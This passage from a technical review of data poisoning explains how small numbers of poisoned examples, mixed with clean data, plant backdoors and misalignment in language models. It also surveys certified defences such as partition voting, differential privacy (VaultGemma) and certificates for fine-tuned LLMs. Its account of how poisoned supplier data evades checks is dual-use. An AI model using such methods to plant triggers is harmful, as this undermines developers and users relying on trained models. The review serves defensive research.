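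Measurements inside two of the German students fit this account. In the original model, the instruction to speak German shifted the activations by 736 units at one late layer. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the activations moved 100 units in the German direction for Michael and 51 for other names, too little to change its language. In the student trained on the mixture, they moved 600 units for Michael, and the shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction.

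The formula wrongly predicts that poisoned data alone never works. Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000, and with 200,000 it always did so. The formula also doesn't account for batches, so it can't explain why the batch size mattered.

The formula predicts a peak at an intermediate share of poisoned data when the total number of examples is fixed. The peak is at a share of $\sqrt q/(1+\sqrt q)$, which is one half for perfectly matched clean data. The German experiment peaked at 30% to 35%, which is close enough because the predicted curve is nearly flat there. But Qwen3-8B's 19th-century answers were most common when 2% to 15% of the examples were poisoned. That would require a $q$ of about 0.03 or less, which seems too low for clean examples that contain the same request. The formula is best read as explaining the direction of the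 effects, not their size.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives another non-monotonic effect in ridge regression, where poisoning a larger share of the data raises the weight on a weak trigger but can lower the weight on a strong one.

### Studies in which clean data made little difference

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. The two findings may be compatible, because adding clean data in the regression has much less effect once there is already enough of it. In the table, going from 0 to 90 clean examples raises the trigger weight by 0.36, while going from 990 to 9,990 raises it by less than 0.01.

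Their fine-tuning experiments never tested the lower end of that range. For each poisoned example, they included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger, which is exactly the matching clean data needed in the regression. With 100 of each, $b$ is already 0.84, and its maximum is 0.91. The harmless instructions they added are closer to the Alpaca data. In pretraining, each poisoned document began with ordinary text, and even the smallest corpus had about 6 billion tokens to contrast with the poisoned documents. Pallakonda and colleagues also always included at least 795 clean examples. They found that the clean data kept their backdoor tied to its trigger, and that the backdoor stopped being hidden once poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

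A second difference is how far the behaviour has to carry over from the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues tested their backdoors on the same kind of input they had poisoned, whereas Clarke and colleagues trained on number lists and tested on conversation. This could matter, since the patch in the digit experiment worked without clean data on the digits that had been poisoned and needed clean data only to affect the others.

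Clean data adds less when poisoned examples are already effective alone. Clarke and colleagues found no homeopathic learning with risky financial advice, where 200 poisoned examples with an inoculation prompt were enough to make at least 44% of answers under that prompt misaligned. Clean data mainly removed the misalignment under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment*, an earlier study by Dubiński and colleagues, found a similar result with insecure code. When test prompts resembled the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when insecure code made up 20% of the training mixture, and 25.0% when it made up 90%. On some questions, however, more insecure code led to less misalignment. On a question about what the model would wish for, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, and six training runs at each of three shares confirmed that the drop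 at higher shares was not noise.

In some studies, clean data clearly weakened the poison. According to Clarke and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) nearly eliminated subliminal learning by taking a quarter of the data from a teacher without the trait. If that data had no trigger to separate the two sources, the regression would have only the task weight, $m/(m+c+\lambda)$. With 100 poisoned examples, this weight falls from 0.91 to 0.09 as the number of clean examples $c$ rises from 0 to 990, because the clean data contradicts the poisoned data instead of clarifying it.

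Nobody has tested these explanations directly. Repeating Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments without the matching refusals would be a good start. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining or large models, so it is unknown whether homeopathic learning occurs in either.

### Counts that depend on the rest of the data

The number of inserted examples therefore means little without a description of the surrounding data. Suppose we call Qwen3-8B's behaviour reversed when it answers Michael in German more than half the time. Then 1,500 poisoned lists are enough to reverse it if the training set also contains 100,000 clean lists, but 100,000 poisoned lists are not enough without any clean ones.

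Adding or deleting harmless examples can also reverse a behaviour. If a training set already contains the 5,000 poisoned lists, adding ordinary number lists is enough to activate the backdoor, and deleting the ordinary lists deactivates it. A search limited to suspicious examples would miss both changes.

Scores for single examples have the same limitation. In the regression with 100 poisoned examples, the first clean example raises the trigger weight by about 0.02, while an identical one added to the 990 raises it by 0.000008, a difference of more than 2,000-fold. Influence scores computed on one data set can therefore be badly wrong after a developer filters that set or combines it with another.

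This is a problem for a developer who checks an outside supplier's data by fine-tuning a model on it alone. The 970 reward-hacking examples would have looked nearly harmless in such a test, yet mixing 194 of them with 776 clean ones more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers. A developer who read the data might notice the reward hacking, but would find nothing in the German teacher's lists.

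A better test would mix the supplier's data with similar clean data before training, then try prompts containing features found only in the supplier's examples. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such features, for instance by standardising the templates or tags that show which model wrote an example. They have not tested this as a defence, but removing the names eliminated the German replies in all nine attempts. Removing the distinguishing feature would be harder with real data, where it could be a writing style or a subject that nobody has thought to standardise.

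## Training methods that certify a number of tolerated changes

The experiments on neural networks in the earlier sections give only upper bounds. Rubinstein and Hopkins could prove lower bounds for linear regression because its solution has an exact formula. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers usually change the training method to make a proof possible. The certificate then applies to the new method, not to ordinary training.

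### One network for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits each example's influence to one model among many. It splits the training set into parts, trains a separate network on each part, and has the networks vote on every prediction. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example's content into a number, determines which part each example goes into. For images, the function adds up the pixel values. Because the rule depends only on the example itself, adding or deleting one example changes only one part. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples and fix the random seeds, so that an unchanged part always produces the same network.

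Suppose 100 networks vote 70 to 30 for the correct class. At worst, each added or deleted example makes one network switch to the rival class, which cuts the lead of 40 by two. After 19 changes the vote is 51 to 49, and after 20 it is tied. A fixed order of the classes decides ties, so the prediction survives any 20 changes if the correct class wins a tie and any 19 if it doesn't. If the leading class has $a$ votes and its closest rival has $b$, the certificate is

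$$k=\left\lfloor\frac{a-b-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

With ties going to the correct class, the removal and insertion counts for this prediction are at least 21. Rewriting an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the new content may belong in a different part, so the certificate covers only ten rewritten examples. If an attacker can change only labels, the developer can assign examples to parts by their images alone, and the certificate covers 20 flipped labels.

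The proof works for any kind of network because it assumes that one changed example can make a network vote for anything. It also shows that if up to 20 of the training examples are already poisoned, training without them would have given the same prediction.

In 2020, Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows how many added or deleted training images the certificate covered for at least half of the test images.

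| Training images | Parts | Changes covered | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of networks, so splitting the data into more parts allows larger certificates. But each network then has less data to learn from, and on harder datasets the networks' votes agree less. Certificates for flipped labels are larger, because every network can use features learned from all the images without their labels. On CIFAR-10 they reached 392 flipped labels with 89% accuracy, assuming nobody had tampered with the images.

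The certificate of nine changes for CIFAR-10 applies to a vote among 50 networks, whereas *Datamodels* studied networks trained on the whole collection, so nine is not a lower bound on the number of deletions in *Datamodels*.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) certifies more changes by using each example to train several networks. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues drop the assumption that one flipped label can change a network's vote. Suppose ten networks vote 7 to 3, ties go to the rival, and each of the seven would change its vote only after 50 flips in its own part of the training data. An attacker has to change two votes, which takes 100 flips, but the original calculation assumes that 2 are enough. With very wide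 networks on CIFAR-10, this approach certified a median of 219 flips using 10 parts, compared with 173 using 1,000.

### Differential privacy

A developer can instead add enough randomness to training to hide the effect of any one example. Researchers developed this approach, called *differential privacy*, to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in its training set, but the same guarantee limits how much a poisoned example can affect the model.

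Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $A$ and $B$ be any two data sets that differ in one example. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(A)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(B)\in S]+\delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible models. $S$ might contain all the models that refuse fewer than half of a list of harmful requests. One changed example can then multiply the probability of getting such a model by at most $e^\varepsilon$, plus the small term $\delta$.

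To cover $k$ changes, make them one at a time and write $P_0$ for the probability with all $k$ changes, $P_1$ with one of them undone, and so on down to $P_k$ for the original data. Applying the definition twice gives

$$P_0\le e^{\varepsilon}P_1+\delta\le e^{2\varepsilon}P_2+\delta(1+e^{\varepsilon}).$$

After $k$ applications, this becomes

$$P_0\le e^{k\varepsilon}P_k+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

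This property is called *group privacy*. The bound grows exponentially with the number of changes, whereas the winner's lead in a partition vote shrinks by only two votes per change.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Each training step limits the size of every example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. The guarantee, with $\varepsilon=2.0$ and $\delta=1.1\times10^{-10}$, protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, with each repeat counted separately.

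The guarantee compares training on a sequence with training on an empty placeholder in its place, which *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) calls a "ghost record" with zero gradient. Adding or deleting a sequence therefore counts as one change, and rewriting it counts as two. The next table applies the formula to a behaviour that would appear in 0.1% of training runs on the original data.

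| Sequences changed | Multiplier if added or deleted | Added term | Highest probability if added or deleted | Highest probability if rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.74% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 403 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 40% | No limit |
| 250 | 1.4 × 10²¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁰⁶ | No limit | No limit |

The bound is more useful for a behaviour that clean training would never produce, such as writing gibberish after an arbitrary phrase, because its first term is then zero. Eleven added sequences could plant the behaviour with a probability of at most 6%, and twelve with at most 46%. With thirteen, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would fill about 410 sequences of this length. To guarantee that 250 added sequences could not raise a behaviour's probability from 0.1% after clean training to 50%, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about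 0.025, which is 80 times smaller than VaultGemma's and would require far more noise.

The formula assumes that every change does the most damage the definition permits, so an uninformative bound doesn't mean that 250 sequences would succeed against VaultGemma. A direct analysis of $k$ simultaneous changes can give a tighter bound. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for small image classifiers, using the full range of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pairs that the training noise satisfies instead of a single pair. It certifies more correct predictions than earlier methods.

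Unlike a vote, differential privacy covers every behaviour at once, including backdoors with triggers the developer has never thought of. But it only limits the probability that a training run produces a given behaviour, so it can't guarantee that a particular finished model is free of it.

### What private training costs

VaultGemma trained on about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four passes through a data set of 13 trillion. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model of its size would need only 20 billion. Private training needs very large batches to average out the noise, and each of VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences.

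Despite all this computation, the model is much weaker than Google's ordinary model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues say it performs as well as non-private models from about five years earlier.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

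Part of the gap comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older design and training data, rather than from privacy. But Feldman's argument about rare examples would predict the large gap in factual knowledge. If a fact appears in only one sequence, and a model trained privately with $\varepsilon=2$ would answer correctly 1% of the time without that sequence, including the sequence can raise this to at most 7.4%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found that VaultGemma made more factual errors in its writing than Gemma 3. Its average factual accuracy was 43% on AI topics, compared with 52% for Gemma 3, and 40% on science topics, compared with 50%.

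Sinha and colleagues tested the private model for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training texts and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorised text, even when they counted near matches, whereas every non-private Gemma model had memorised some.

### Tracking every model that training could reach

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single network trained by gradient descent. The method calculates a bound for one data set and model, whereas the stability bounds of Hardt and colleagues hold for every data set.

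For each parameter, Sosnin and colleagues track the lowest and highest values that training could reach under up to $k$ changes to the data. At every step, they compute the range of each example's gradient over these values, allow for the $k$ most damaging changes in the batch, and update the parameter ranges. If every combination of parameter values within the final ranges gives the same prediction, changing the data in up to $k$ places cannot alter it. The proof requires the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the training settings to stay fixed.

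The ranges can become far too wide because the method treats each parameter and its gradient as if they varied independently. In the earlier example, a running estimate moves 1% of the way towards each of a thousand votes. Flipping the first vote shifts the estimate by 0.02, and every later step shrinks the difference by 1%, leaving less than 0.000001 at the end. But the range calculation combines the lowest estimate with the gradient for the highest one, so the width of the range grows by 1% at each step and reaches about 415, even though the estimate always stays between −1 and 1. Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few passes through the data to get a useful guarantee.

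Encoding the whole training run as one optimisation problem avoids much of this. For a ten-parameter model with 128 training points and one flipped label, it reduced the combined width of the ranges from 340 to 15 but increased the computing time from 2 seconds to 54 minutes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses the same kind of optimisation to certify unmodified training exactly, so a prediction is left uncertified only if some permitted change could alter it. Such problems can become intractable as the network and the number of training steps grow.

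The simple ranges work on somewhat larger networks if most of the parameters are frozen. Sosnin and colleagues certified a network that predicts steering angles from road images, but fine-tuned only its final layers. They also fine-tuned the last layer of a small network on retinal scans, using batches of 6,000. The certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning when about 600 scans per batch could be mislabelled. On MNIST, their method took seconds and a vote among 3,000 networks took about 20 hours, but the vote gave stronger guarantees at every attack size they compared.

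### Exact counts for very wide networks

If only the labels can change, the tolerance of very wide networks can be certified exactly, because training such a network is equivalent to fitting a model with a fixed kernel. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gave the first exact certificates of this kind, but the calculation was practical for only a few hundred labelled examples.

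Mohgaonkar and colleagues made it fast enough for the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. They use such strong regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting individual labels, that every training example gets the same weight whatever its label. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for a new input $x$ is the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\,K(x_i,x),$$

where $K(x_i,x)$ is the similarity between $x$ and training example $i$. This is the thousand votes again, except that similar examples have more votes. Flipping label $i$ changes the sum by $2K(x_i,x)$, so the attacker's best plan is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction until the sign changes. The number of flips this takes is the exact alteration count for changes to labels. The strong regularisation also explains why one flip is no longer enough to reverse the prediction for the relabelled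 example, as it was in the kernel model that fitted every label.

On CIFAR-10, this method certified some correct predictions against as many as 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. Levine and Feizi's vote had certified none beyond 500. But the network in this experiment was infinitely wide, had one hidden layer with linear activation, and took its input features from a separately trained network. A network of finite width $w$ differs from the infinite one by an amount of order $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, so its certificate is approximate.

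### The lethal dose conjecture

Better training methods could produce larger certificates, but there may be a limit. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the best learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to usually predict a given input's label correctly, then no learner trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than about $N/n$ changes. An adversary who knows the data distribution can reduce the learner to guessing by adding and deleting that many examples on average.

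They prove the conjecture for $m$ equally common kinds of input, where examples of one kind give no information about the others. A learner needs about $m$ examples before it is likely to have seen a given kind, so $n$ is about $m$. The full data set has about $N/m$ examples of that kind, and an adversary who changes all of them controls the learner's predictions for that kind. They also prove the conjecture when each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. The rate that Hanneke and colleagues proved for targeted poisoning fits the same pattern, because their error bound $d\varepsilon$ reaches 1 when the adversary changes $N/d$ examples.

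If the conjecture is true, partition voting is close to the best possible method. When the data is split into $N/n$ parts of $n$ examples each, every network has just enough data to be right more often than not. The correct class then leads by some fixed share of the $N/n$ votes, so the certificate is proportional to $N/n$. If 1,000 photographs are enough on CIFAR-10, $N/n$ is 50, and the median certificate with 50 parts was 9. Learning more from the same data should then give larger certificates. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on more varied distortions of each image. At similar accuracy, the number of tolerated changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

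With a tolerance of $N/n$, more data gives more protection only for inputs that the clean data helps to predict. If no amount of clean data is enough to learn the right answer for some input, $n$ is infinite and the tolerance is zero. In the two-feature regression, if no clean example had the rare feature, one added example would determine the prediction for every input that has that feature. A backdoor trigger is such a feature, so the conjecture doesn't conflict with the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found. The conjecture describes the best possible learner, and a single network trained on all the data may tolerate far fewer changes.

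Partition voting can still help against a trigger if the trigger doesn't change the predictions of networks trained without it, since $k$ poisoned examples can change at most $k$ votes. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this condition as a requirement that the trigger fail when no training data is poisoned. But the certificate depends on the networks' votes on the input with the trigger attached, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't collect those votes.

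Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify models against triggers of limited size without needing to know the trigger. They train many models on random samples of the data, with noise added to the examples and to the test input. Their certificates cover a number of altered training examples together with any change to the test input up to a chosen size. They don't cover added or deleted examples.

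Each of these tolerances applies to a single input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture overestimates the effect of attacks on overall accuracy, because different inputs may require different poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi's certified accuracies are pessimistic for the same reason, since they are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of changes, up to the full limit, for each test image.

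### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended partition voting from classifiers to language models. The models vote on each token of a reply, and the winning token is added to the text before they vote on the next one. To change the reply, an attacker must change the vote on at least one of its original tokens while the text before it is still the same, so the smallest certificate among those tokens covers the whole reply.

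Keeping a reply exactly the same is different from preventing a particular harmful one. Suppose 100 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, with 45 choosing "I", 40 "Sorry" and 15 "Sure". Changing three votes is enough to replace "I" with "Sorry", which may make no difference to the user. To make "Sure" win, an attacker must change 19 votes, 12 from "I" and 7 from "Sorry".

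In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 to choose among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and trained a small set of added weights on each part, producing 500 models. For the median test request, an attacker would have to add or delete at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 models.

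The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by splitting the data instead of training one model on all 50,000 examples. Training took under two hours on a single GPU, but running the 500 models one after another increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

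The certificates for preference training are much smaller. Ghitu and Wicker split a public set of preference pairs into 20 parts and used DPO to train models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on these parts. With 20 models, the method can certify at most ten changes, whatever the size of the data set. The table gives the share of test prompts with a certificate for the first token of the reply, which matters because refusals depend heavily on their opening words.

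| Model | Cannot change: 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes | Cannot become the harmful token: 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% |

The guarantee that a reply stays the same covers only the reply's first few words. On average, it covered about six tokens against one change to the training data and half a token or less against nine. Ghitu and Wicker conclude that SFT is more secure than DPO, but their SFT and DPO experiments also differ in the task and the number of parts.

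The vote reduced the success of an attack too large for its certificates to cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the worst-case attack success rate was 48.9% for a single model and 5.7% for the vote. A different attack of that size might do more damage, because the certificates here cover at most ten changes, far fewer than 10% of the data.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* trains a single model with DPO after removing the $K$ preference pairs with the highest impact. A second version gives such pairs less weight instead. Removing suspicious pairs can limit the damage from flipped labels, but doesn't by itself prove that a particular reply would stay the same.

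Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the voting models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could affect every vote. Certifying pretraining in the same way would mean splitting the pretraining data into parts and pretraining a separate model on each. Covering 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 parts, even if the vote were unanimous. With a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, each model would get 11.8 billion tokens, enough for 590 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have 500 models of that size instead of one with 32 billion parameters.
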